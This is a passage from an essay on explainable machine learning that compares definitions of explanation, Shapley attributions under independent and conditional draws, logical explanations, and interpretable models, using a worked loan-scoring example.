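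But an audience can also limit the form of an explanation, and this can change what the explanation claims about the model as well as how it is worded. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, and recommend choosing E with this in mind. Suppose the lender's formula is income minus a tenth of rent. An auditor could receive the whole formula. If the applicant could only use a formula with one feature, the one that predicts actual applicants' scores with the least squared error would be 0.92 times income. The coefficient is below 1 because applicants with higher incomes usually pay higher rent. This simpler formula would typically be wrong by about 0.06.

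In GFGE, fitting this shorter formula would count as additional analysis, which may not be added silently in the final step. Zhong would therefore have to treat the need for a one-feature formula as part of the question or the context. That seems reasonable, because the audience does not need to be a separate argument of the function as long as it can influence the queries and the class of allowed explanations before the analyst looks for the best one.

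### Test error and other awkward cases

This definition is general enough to include things that few people would call explanations. Test error is a statistic of a function, and so are measures of fairness and of robustness to small changes in the input. (Strictly, test error needs a joint distribution over inputs and outcomes, because it compares predictions with actual outcomes.) Bordt and colleagues accept this and regard such measures as fundamentally similar to explanations. Méloux and colleagues likewise treat a benchmark score as an explanation consisting of a single number, and call benchmarking arguably the simplest form of interpretability. But telling an applicant that the lender's predictor is right 90 per cent of the time would not explain why the lender refused them.

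A rule that excludes every quantity that depends on the outcomes y would be the wrong way to exclude test error, because it would also exclude permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. The rule would still admit a check for demographic parity, which needs only the predictions and the protected attribute.

Bordt and colleagues also require a statistic to have an *interpretation*, which means that it formalises an intuitive concept and that the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactuals meet this requirement because they formalise the question of what would have to change to get a different output. Since the concept is informal, nobody can strictly prove that a statistic captures it, but one can argue that it does, for example by showing that several independent attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent. This happened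 with the definitions of computability that Turing, Church and others proposed in the 1930s. Another way is to list the properties that any formalisation should have and show that only one candidate has them all.

Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions fail the requirement. Attributions are supposed to show which features are important to a prediction, but different methods often give very different numbers for the same prediction, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. As with rent in the loan example, "important" can mean that the formula uses a feature or that the feature carries information about the score. A method could have a clear interpretation if its inventors said which of these it measures.

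Benchmarks do not remove the problem. Bordt and colleagues point out that it would be absurd to collect representative distributions and test whether the mean or the median interprets them better. People know how to use each because they know what it measures. For the same reason, Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic will formalise a concept as broad as trust.

However, test error meets the requirement, since it has one of the clearest interpretations. If it is low, the model will probably be right about the next case. The requirement does exclude a complicated statistic whose meaning nobody can state. Wolf and colleagues have a similar difficulty with their own criterion. They call an explanation *valid* if one can recover the model's output from it, so an explanation that merely repeated the output would pass. They hope people will be able to understand the explanations,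 but say that this part cannot be formalised.

The question argument handles test error better. Test error answers "How often is this model right?", which is a reasonable question about a model, but it doesn't answer "Why did the lender refuse me?" Van Fraassen reserves the word "explanation" for answers to why-questions, while Bordt and colleagues deliberately include answers to other intuitive questions. The choice between these usages is partly about wording. Under either one, an applicant who asks why they were refused and gets an error rate has received a true answer to a different question.

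### When the input-output function is not enough

The first argument of the definition, f, also needs care because two neural networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose one network passes the applicant's income straight to the output. Another adds income and rent in an inner unit, a = x1 + x2, and then subtracts the rent. Both give every applicant a score equal to their income, so anything computed from the input-output function alone will be the same for both.

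But some questions have different answers for the two networks. If a rule prohibited the lender from processing rent at all, the second network would break it and the first would not. An engineer could ask what score the applicant at (1, 1) would get if someone set the inner unit a to 0. The score would be −1 in the second network, but the first network has no such unit.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that explanation algorithms for deep networks often depend on how the network represents its function. The first argument of those algorithms would have to come from the space of the network's weights instead of the space of functions. Méloux and colleagues include the network's internal parts in C, so that queries can cover what would happen if someone changed them. They object that a statistical description of a function can't support such claims, which require a causal model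 of the network. The disagreement seems smaller once the weights and the network's layout are arguments, because together they determine what the network would do after any change to an inner unit.

According to Bordt and colleagues, researchers use the definition in different ways. A post-hoc method uses one fixed statistic for all functions, while *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, usually starts with one network and looks for a statistic that reveals something about it. In both cases, Bordt and colleagues would ask which concrete questions the result can answer.

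### Relative to a question, but still a matter of fact

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation can depend on the question, on who will use it and on which answers one allows without being arbitrary. They accept that there is no single correct explanation of a neural network, because the appropriate description depends on one's purposes. But once someone has fixed μ, E and D, finding the best explanation is, in their words, an "objective inference problem".

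Suppose one person asks how much the score from the lender that scores by income changes when rent rises by 1 and income stays the same. The answer is 0. Another person asks for the average score among applicants whose rent is 1. The answer is 0.8, the correlation between rent and income. The predictor and applicants are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because the questions do, and neither answer depends on what the person asking would prefer. It would be a mistake to report the 0.8 as evidence that the formula uses rent. Méloux and colleagues class this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

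Several explanations may still tie for the lowest risk, as they did when μ contained only the applicant's own case. The task's queries then do not determine a single best explanation. Analysts also have only a finite number of queries and inputs, so they have to estimate the best explanation and can get it wrong. These are ordinary problems of inference, and they do not make the answer depend on the analyst's taste.

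The choice of the task is harder to defend as objective. The second lender, which scores by rent alone, might not want to admit this. It could restrict E to formulas that use only income. The best such formula for actual applicants is 0.8 times income, and the lender could truthfully call it the best explanation in its class. This is a milder form of the objection to van Fraassen. Méloux and colleagues concede that their framework does not prevent people from choosing a task that favours a particular explanation.

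They ask researchers to state the task and to report the lowest risk that any allowed explanation achieves. With squared error, the income formula would have a risk of 0.36, compared with a total score variance of 1, so a regulator could see that the formula leaves out something substantial. Queries that varied rent while holding income fixed would expose the problem more directly. These checks help only if the lender reports E and the risk honestly, or if someone else can run the predictor. The function view makes it possible to say what is wrong with the lender's explanation, but it does not provide a rule for choosing the right task, which depends on what the applicant or the regulator is entitled to know.

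### Explanation as a social exchange

A rival view starts from how people explain things to each other. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) draw on Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation. They conclude that good answers to why-questions are contrastive, selective and socially interactive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they expect a few relevant causes instead of all of them, and they can ask follow-up questions or disagree.

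By this standard, Mittelstadt and colleagues find that most methods do not produce explanations. Surrogates are closer to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. An expert who knows where it fails can use it to answer what-if questions, but a layperson who does not may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues want the field to develop interactive methods that help people contest decisions.

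An example adapted from Miller shows what an approximation can miss. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has only two wings, they may decide it is a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. One number therefore can't easily describe how much their belief depends on the wings. A linear approximation, which assigns one weight to each feature, cannot represent these relationships.

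All of this is compatible with treating an explanation as the value of a function. "Why a bee and not a fly?" and "Why a bee and not a spider?" can have different answers under a definition that takes the question as an input. The first answer cites the wings, and the second cites both legs and wings. Limiting the complexity of explanations in E allows for selection. Interaction also fits to some extent. In Zhong's framework, the recipient's feedback can change the question and the context, and the analyst then runs the relevant steps again, so a conversation is a series of explanations, each with its own inputs.

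The two views conflict more seriously over what makes an explanation successful. If an explanation is a social exchange, it seems natural to judge it by whether the listener is satisfied or trusts the system. A false explanation can meet this standard, since Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people accept predictions more readily when an explanation accompanies them, often without examining it carefully. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not endorse the standard, because they worry about explanations that give false assurance. They also demand that people be able to contest a decision, which requires an accurate explanation, because an applicant who appeals on the basis of a false reason will be arguing about the wrong thing.

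The other disagreement is about who explanations are for. Bordt and colleagues consider the similarity between algorithmic and human explanations superficial, and expect most methods to help mainly experts, as most statistical techniques do, though they make an exception for counterfactuals. Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with the people who receive the decisions. Their human-centred view identifies a gap in the formal definitions, which take the question as given. A refused applicant may not know that "does rent matter?" has several meanings, or which of them would help. Whatever the choice of μ, E and D, someone usually has to talk to the applicant to find out.

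## How the choice of data changes the explanation

Suppose the loan applicant wants to know how much of their score comes from their income and how much from their rent. A feature attribution gives one number for each. Many popular attributions use the Shapley value, and their numbers depend on the predictor, the applicant, and data about other people.

### The Shapley value for two features

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. How much a member adds can depend on who is already in the group. Shapley therefore imagined the members joining one at a time, and averaged how much each one raised the earnings over every possible order of joining.

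For a predictor, the features are the members and the output is the earnings. Let v stand for the output when one knows only some of the features. Two features can join in two orders, so the Shapley values are

income: ½ [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(rent)]

rent: ½ [v(rent) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(income)]

They add up to v(both) − v(neither), the difference between the applicant's score and the score one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant.

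The lender's predictor, f(x1, x2) = x1, needs an income and a rent before it will return anything. Someone has to decide what v(rent) means when the income is missing. The usual solution is to fill the gap with other applicants' incomes and average the resulting scores, and there are two common ways to choose those incomes. With *independent draws* the analyst takes them from all applicants, whatever rent they pay. With *conditional draws* the analyst takes them only from applicants whose rent is the same as this applicant's. (The literature also calls independent draws "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional draws "observational".)

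For the applicant at (1, 1), the two methods give these values:

| What one knows | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Income is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent is 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the analyst knows neither feature, the expected score is the mean income, 0. If the analyst knows the income is 1, the score is 1 whatever rent the analyst fills in. The methods differ only when the analyst knows just the rent. One method then uses the mean income of all applicants, which is 0, while the other uses the mean income of applicants with a rent of 1, which is 0.8 because income and rent are correlated.

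With independent draws:

income: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

rent: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

With conditional draws:

income: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

rent: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

Both calculations use the same applicants and differ only in how the analyst uses their data. Different data can also change the explanation when the method stays the same. If income and rent have correlation ρ, conditional draws attribute 1 − ρ/2 to income and ρ/2 to rent for an applicant at (1, 1). In a town where the correlation was only 0.3, the same predictor would give such an applicant the same score, but the attributions would be 0.85 and 0.15. At a correlation of 0, the two methods agree.

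One feature can also determine another by a fixed rule, as a job grade might determine a salary. *RelShap* (2026) considers a predictor that adds two such features, each multiplied by a weight. If the explainer draws the two values independently, each feature's share is its weight times its value's distance from the mean. If the explainer takes the rule into account, half of the salary's share moves to the job grade.

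In practice the lender doesn't know the distribution, so conditional draws have to come from a list of records. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider someone whose every feature value is unique in the records. If no other applicant has an income of exactly 1 or a rent of exactly 1, the only matching record is the applicant's own, so v(income) and v(rent) are both 1. Each feature then gets half the credit, whatever the correlation between them. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to a set of diabetes records would make the values unique, and all ten features would then get identical attributions. An analyst can average over similar records instead of exact matches, but the attributions then depend on how the analyst defines "similar".

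### Changing the comparison group

An analyst who uses independent draws must still choose whom to compare the applicant with. For a linear predictor, Chen and colleagues calculate a feature's attribution by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's mean. The lender's coefficient on income is 1 and the applicant's income is 1, so the attribution to income is 1 minus the group's mean income. When the comparison group is all applicants, whose mean income is 0, the attribution is +1.

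Suppose the analyst instead compares the applicant with the people the lender approved last month, when its cut-off was lower. Their mean income is 1.5, which a cut-off of about 0.97 would produce. Then v(neither) and v(rent) are both 1.5, v(income) and v(both) are both 1, and income gets ½ (1 − 1.5) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = −0.5. Rent still gets 0. The predictor and the applicant haven't changed, but income now lowers the score instead of raising it, because an income of 1 is high for an applicant but low for an approved borrower.

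The group can be a single person. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley. If the applicant is compared with their sister, whose income is 1.6, income gets a share of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a refused applicant may only want to hear about things they can change. An analyst can therefore choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, for instance, so that age gets no share of the difference.

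Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that an attribution with independent draws is an average of such one-to-one comparisons. In one of their examples, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, and 90% of the applicants are men. For a man who is a good lifter, being male gets 0.1 when the analyst compares him with actual applicants, because the average recommendation is 0.9. It gets 0.5 if the analyst gives every combination of sex and lifting ability equal weight, because half of those combinations are male. Lifting ability gets 0 in both cases. With conditional draws, sex and lifting ability get 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Someone checking the model for discrimination could see these equal numbers and miss that the model uses only sex.

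Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison to suit the question. Similarly, *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each unusual electricity meter reading with readings that resemble it, instead of with the whole dataset. That makes sense for finding what is odd about a reading, but it would be a poor choice for the loan applicant, whose income would get a number near 0 because similar applicants also have incomes near 1.

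Software often uses a sample of the comparison group to save time, and the choice of sample can change the explanation. With 100 randomly chosen applicants, the sample's mean income would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2, so income's attribution would usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated calculations with samples of this size while keeping the trained model and the input fixed. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values. For one neural network trained on credit data, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs of runs. The attributions changed little, but many were close together, so small changes reordered them. Hwang and colleagues do not conclude that the samples caused all of this variation, because the software may have other sources of randomness.

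They also tested a shortcut that replaces the sample with a few weighted cluster averages. Its results varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree on the same data, the top three features it identified differed from those for the full training data by more than the threshold they had set in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random samples. This is because the cluster averages are a different comparison group, whereas a random sample gives a noisy estimate of the comparison with the whole group. Consistent results between runs are therefore weak evidence that the analyst has made the intended comparison.

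### Which draws are right

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional draws. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, they approximated these draws with independent ones, and other researchers worked on improving the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that SHAP should be defined with independent draws.

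The argument distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A person's actual rent and income may influence each other or share a cause, but the numbers are separate inputs to a program, and anyone can change one without changing the other. To learn how an input affects the output, one sets it to a value and draws the other inputs from their usual distribution, independently of that value. This requires no assumptions about how applicants' features affect each other, because the only causal relation involved is between the program's inputs and its output.

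Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional draws can give credit to a feature the predictor never uses, such as the 0.4 given to rent. In their diabetes study, a linear model did not use seven of its ten features, yet conditional draws gave those seven non-zero attributions. This is consistent with Shapley's proof that his value is the only one to satisfy a short list of conditions, one of which is that a member who never adds anything gets nothing. That condition is about v, and with conditional draws, learning the rent raises v from 0 to 0.8, so rent counts as a contributing member even though f does not use it. Because the proof applies to whichever v the analyst has chosen, it can't be used to decide which draws to use.

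Independent draws also have a drawback. They can pair an income of 1 with a rent of −2, although such an applicant would be extremely rare. This is harmless for f = x1, but a neural network trained on real applicants may give strange outputs for combinations absent from its training data. An attribution that includes these outputs can be faithful to the model, but it may largely describe behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that these combinations are known to inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

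Chen and colleagues, who hold that the refused borrower and the biologist need different attributions, ran an experiment for each. For the borrower, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the features to their means one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. I find this less impressive than it sounds, because that ranking was almost certain to do better. In a linear model, the attribution from independent draws is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its mean, and logistic regression is linear in the log odds, which Chen and colleagues measured.

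Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because the right answer did not depend on either method. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 from a model that tends to pick one gene out of each correlated group. But independent draws did about as well once the researchers trained a different kind of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Even a biologist who wants credit spread across correlated genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

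Explanations based on conditional draws also depend on which features the analyst lists. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the others received less. Similarly, in the loan example, income would get the full 1 instead of 0.6 if the analyst left rent off the list. Chen and colleagues say this effect could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a protected attribute, though they concede that checking correlations would also work.

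Independent draws measure how the score changes if we set one input and leave the rest as they usually are. Conditional draws measure how our best guess of the score changes when we learn that input. Even for this second purpose, rent's 0.4 is hard to use. Learning the rent raises the best guess by 0.8 before the income is known, but doesn't change it afterward. The 0.4 is the average of these two effects, and an applicant who sees only the average can't recover either of them.

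Researchers have not settled whether to use independent or conditional draws. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of common SHAP software default to independent draws, but it develops statistical methods for conditional draws. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional draws standard and does not consider independent ones. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) applies conditional draws to the predictor x1 + x2 + x1x2 and gets attributions containing the squares of both features, which are not in the formula. It favours changing the definition to use a different kind of average, which allows for correlation but stays closer to the formula.

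Some researchers take into account how features cause one another in the world. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) lets features join only in orders that respect the causal structure. If income influences rent, income has to join before rent and gets all the credit, even with conditional draws. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps every order but bases the credit on what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

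In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their choices along with their results. I think this is right about attributions that divide a difference among features, since a difference needs something to compare with. But some other kinds of explanation seem to need no data at all.

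### Explanations without a dataset

The *gradient* of f is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the lender's predictor, it is 1 for income and 0 for rent. Calculating it doesn't require the distribution of applicants, so it is the same whatever the correlation. Bordt and colleagues include the derivative among their statistics in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*.

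The units do affect the rate. The rate for income is 1 because the lender measures income in standard deviations, and the standard deviation is calculated from data. If the lender measured income in pounds, the rate would be very small. This matters when someone compares the gradients of two features to decide which is more important, though the rate for rent is 0 in any units.

The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. If the lender turns scores into approvals with a cut-off of 1.5, a slight change to an income of 1 does not affect the refusal, so the gradient of the decision is 0 for both features. *Integrated Gradients* avoids this kind of limitation by adding up the gradients of a score along a path from a baseline to the input, so the explanation again depends on a comparison. Sarpong and Commey apply it to f = x1x2 at (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ with a baseline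 of (0, 0), but x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1 when the baseline is (1, 0).

Logical explanations are a better test of the objection because they can explain a decision without a baseline. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The guarantee has to hold over a defined set of inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) defines this set as every combination of values that the features can take, which requires no records of actual people.

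Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that explanations can change when some combinations of feature values are impossible. One of their examples can be adapted to a loan decision. A lender refuses everyone with a low income and ignores rent. For an applicant with a low income and a low rent, the only abductive explanation is the low income. But if nobody with a high income pays a low rent, then everyone with a low rent has a low income, so a low rent also guarantees a refusal. The classifier and the applicant are unchanged, but there is a new explanation, which cites a feature the classifier doesn't use.

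Cooper and Amgoud call the new explanation superfluous. They propose keeping only explanations that cover as many of the possible cases as they can. Low income covers applicants with either level of rent, while low rent covers only some of them, so their rule removes low rent. This resolves the example, but explanations still depend on which inputs are possible. For example, a bank might lend to anyone who has an account or a card with it. If cards and accounts were unrelated, the reason for refusing someone with neither would have to include both facts. If only account holders can have cards, "you have no account" is enough. It covers the same people as the longer reason, so the coverage rule does not remove it.

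Logical explanations therefore depend on the set of possible inputs, but less than Shapley values depend on a dataset, because the set determines only which inputs count and not how common they are. In the original loan example every pair of values is possible, so a rent of 1 never guarantees a score of 1, whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.3. The logical explanation is the same in both towns, while the conditional attributions differ. The logical explanation would change only if the correlation reached 1, because pairs in which rent and income differ would then be impossible.

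Cooper and Amgoud also consider checking explanations against a sample of inputs, which makes them far easier to compute. The explanations then depend again on which sample is used, since a rule that holds in one sample may have a counterexample in another. Sampling saves computation, but they find that the explanations of different cases may no longer be coherent with one another.

The gradient also depends a little on the set of possible inputs. If every applicant's rent equalled their income in standard units, f = x1 and f = x2 would give the same output for every possible applicant. One could then say that the lender's predictor ignores rent only by reading its formula or running it on an applicant who couldn't exist. Both are legitimate ways to study a program, but running it on such an applicant treats inputs that never occur as relevant. The choice between independent and conditional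 draws rests on the same decision about whether such inputs matter.

The gradient at (1, 1) does not depend on a dataset, so a defender of the property view could fairly count it, like the formula, among the things a model has. Shapley attributions do depend on the data. Income's attribution is +1 or −0.5 for the same predictor and the same applicant, depending on whom the applicant is compared with. Someone who reports either number therefore has to say what comparison they used, and someone who reports a logical rule has to say which inputs they took to be possible.

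## Whether an interpretable model explains itself

A person can read the lender's formula and work out its gradient without data about other applicants. If any predictor explains itself, it should be one like this, whose form people can follow. Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for such predictors, and her argument is also a reason to distrust explanations that come from outside the predictor itself.

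### Rudin's two claims

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* recommends models with a restricted form because they "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

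1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These four lines are the whole model, so they cannot misdescribe its computation. A defendant's lawyer can apply them by hand.

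Having the model itself also has an advantage over having answers about it, because a person who reads it may notice things they had not thought to ask about. Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. Anyone who reads the four rules can see that they leave out seriousness too. An explainer returns answers only to the questions someone gives it, so a judge who never thought to ask about seriousness might not find out that it was left out.

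Rudin's second claim is that separate explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, she argues, it would equal the original, so nobody would need the original, which would have been interpretable all along. A separate explanation of a real black box must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

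Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explaining a black box, M1, with a second model, M2, is self-contradictory because it succeeds only if M2 is unnecessary. They reason that if M2 matches M1 completely and faithfully, both are interpretable and M2 is unnecessary. If it does not, the relationship between the two models is itself opaque and requires a third model to explain it. The same problem then applies to the third model, and so on without end.

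### From "different" to "wrong"

Rudin's argument works for an explanation that must give an output for every input. If such an explanation, g, is a different function from the model f, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input, where g is wrong. Surrogates are explanations of this kind, and Rudin says she has them in mind.

Many explanations, however, do not make a claim about every input. Suppose the lender's score is income minus a tenth of the rent, and an applicant learns that their score would rise by 1 if their income rose by 1 and their rent stayed the same. This explanation is true, but it does not give the full formula, because it would also be true if the score were income minus half the rent.

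"Completely faithful" can mean that everything in the explanation is true or that the explanation leaves nothing out. An explanation that leaves nothing out may well have to equal the model, but one that leaves something out need not contain anything false.

Rudin describes a true but partial explanation in an appendix. A lender's model could refuse anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. A client who meets this condition needs to see only that one, because it guarantees a refusal whatever else is in her credit history. The explanation is far shorter than the model and contains no error. Rudin could reply that it comes directly from the model and not from an approximation. That is a fair distinction, but it means that surrogates err because they approximate the model, not simply because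 they differ from it.

The dilemma in Afroogh and colleagues has a similar gap. If someone claims that rent makes no difference to a network's score for a particular applicant, a sceptic can check by changing the rent and running the network again, without a third model. The other half of the dilemma fails too, because a second copy of a neural network matches the first completely but explains nothing. Part of the conclusion also comes from how Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI. Their definition requires the second model to differ meaningfully from the first, since otherwise the first would not be a black box.

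Rudin's better objection to partial explanations is that they can leave out so much that they make no sense. She shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one marking the parts of the image that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the parts that counted as evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Each may be accurate about which pixels affected the output, but neither helps someone who wants to know why the network chose one label over the other. Rudin suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which seems sensible, since a true summary may still omit what a reader needs.

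This objection is about whether an explanation settles someone's question. It can also apply to a model that is easy to read.

### Paths that are longer than the reason

Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home (x1 = 1) or has a guarantor (x2 = 1). The lender uses a decision tree that is about as easy to read as a model can be. The tree checks x1 first, approves the loan if the applicant owns a home, and otherwise checks for a guarantor.

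An applicant who has a guarantor but no home is at (0, 1). The usual way to explain a tree's decision is to give the path the input followed, which here is "you do not own a home, and you have a guarantor". But having a guarantor was enough for approval. The applicant could easily infer from the path that not owning a home had helped them, or that buying one would put their approval at risk.

If the tree checked for a guarantor first, this applicant's path would contain only the fact that matters. The path for a homeowner without a guarantor would then contain an unnecessary fact. Any tree for this rule has to check one of the two features first, so reordering the tests cannot remove unnecessary facts from every applicant's path.

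The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose any one of m features is enough for approval, and the tree checks them in order. An applicant who has only the last feature goes through m tests, m − 1 of which are irrelevant to the approval. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have paths with arbitrarily many unnecessary tests. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees that avoid this entirely.

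To say exactly what is unnecessary, Izza and colleagues use the abductive explanations that came up earlier in connection with impossible inputs. These answer the question "why this output?" with features whose values guarantee it. Another kind of explanation answers the question "why not another output?" Let v be the input that someone wants explained. A set of features Y is a *contrastive explanation* if

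f(x) ≠ f(v) for some input x that has the same values as v outside Y,

and if one cannot remove any feature from Y without making this false. Changing the features in Y can therefore alter the result. Abductive explanations likewise contain nothing that one could remove, but in both cases a different set with fewer features may also exist.

For the rule about homes and guarantors, with the tree that checks homes first, the explanations are:

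| Input (home, guarantor) | Decision | Path | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Refuse | Home, guarantor | {home, guarantor} | {home}, {guarantor} |
| (0, 1) | Approve | Home, guarantor | {guarantor} | {guarantor} |
| (1, 0) | Approve | Home | {home} | {home} |
| (1, 1) | Approve | Home | {home}, {guarantor} | {home, guarantor} |

The last row shows a different problem. When an applicant has both a home and a guarantor, the path contains only the home, which is a correct and sufficient reason. But the contrastive explanation shows, unlike the path, that the applicant could sell the home and still get the loan.

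Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No Silver Bullet*, argue that trees and rule lists need explaining for this reason. They propose calling a model *comprehensible* if a person can inspect it and find a set of features that guarantees the output and contains nothing unnecessary. One of their examples is a tree for tic-tac-toe, adapted from a paper on optimal sparse trees that Rudin co-wrote. Each of its five features records a possible move by player X. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the path tests all five features, but the third and fifth are enough, because when both are 1 the output is the same for all eight combinations of the other three.

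Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also measured how common such redundancy is, using public datasets, two programs that build trees and one that builds rule lists. For each case, they took the explanation a reader would get by following a simple procedure and calculated the share of its facts that a logic program could remove. Many datasets had some cases with no redundancy. In the worst dataset for trees from a program called Interpretable AI, the average was about 60 per cent, and in the worst for rule lists it was about 50 per cent. The other tree-building program did worse. Because these averages come from the worst datasets, they show how bad the problem can get in practice, not how bad it usually is. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they also found that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were unnecessary.

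### Whether a redundant path is a fault

A defender of interpretable models can reply that the path is still correct, because everyone who has no home and has a guarantor gets the loan. The path also records the tests the tree ran, much as MYCIN's traces listed the rules the program had applied. If an auditor asks what the tree checked, the path is the right answer, and {guarantor} leaves out a step.

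This reply is right, but accepting it means giving up part of the property view. The same tree and the same applicant have at least two good explanations, one for the auditor's question and one for an applicant who wants to know what the approval depended on. The auditor can read the first directly from the tree, but the applicant has to reason further to get the second. Izza and colleagues think the difference could matter in medicine, where unnecessary facts might distract a physician from the symptoms crucial to the diagnosis.

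Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, goes much further and calls proposals to use interpretable models "largely discredited". He is one of the main critics of those proposals, and the results on redundancy support a narrower conclusion, that copying out a path does not always give an irreducible reason. One can accept that and still prefer a tree to a neural network. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say there are still important reasons to use trees and rule lists, one of which is that programs can explain them exactly and quickly. Their redundancy checks took a small fraction of a second per case.

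### Rule lists and the question "why not?"

The defender's reply works less well for rule lists, because the rule that produced the output may not be a correct reason for it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example with six yes-or-no features. Features 2, 4 and 6 are all 1, so the second rule in the list applies and the output is 0. These three facts do not guarantee that output, because the second rule is used only when the first does not apply. If features 1 and 3 both changed to 1, the first rule would apply and the output would be 1. A correct reason, from which no fact can be dropped, is that feature 3 is 0 and features 4 and 6 are 1. This reason includes feature 3, which is not in the second rule, and leaves out feature 2.

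A careful reader can work this out by hand for a list as short as the one from CORELS, though its four lines don't state it. Take a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence, for whom the list predicts no arrest. Her prediction comes from the last line, which has no condition that could serve as a reason. Her single prior offence rules out the second and third rules, and either her age or her sex is enough to rule out the first. So there are two abductive explanations, one with her number of offences and her age, and one with her number of offences and her sex. There are also two contrastive explanations, since the prediction could change if she had more offences, or if both her age and her sex were different.

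Longer lists can be much harder. To change a prediction, an input must meet the condition of some rule with a different output and avoid every earlier rule that would give the old output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether such an input exists is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

The proof starts from one of these problems, Boolean satisfiability, which is to set each of several variables to true or false so that a set of requirements, called clauses, are all true. Each clause becomes a rule that outputs 0 if the clause is false. A later rule outputs 1, but an input reaches it only if every clause is true. Anyone who could always tell whether the rule list's output can change from 0 to 1 could therefore solve any satisfiability problem.

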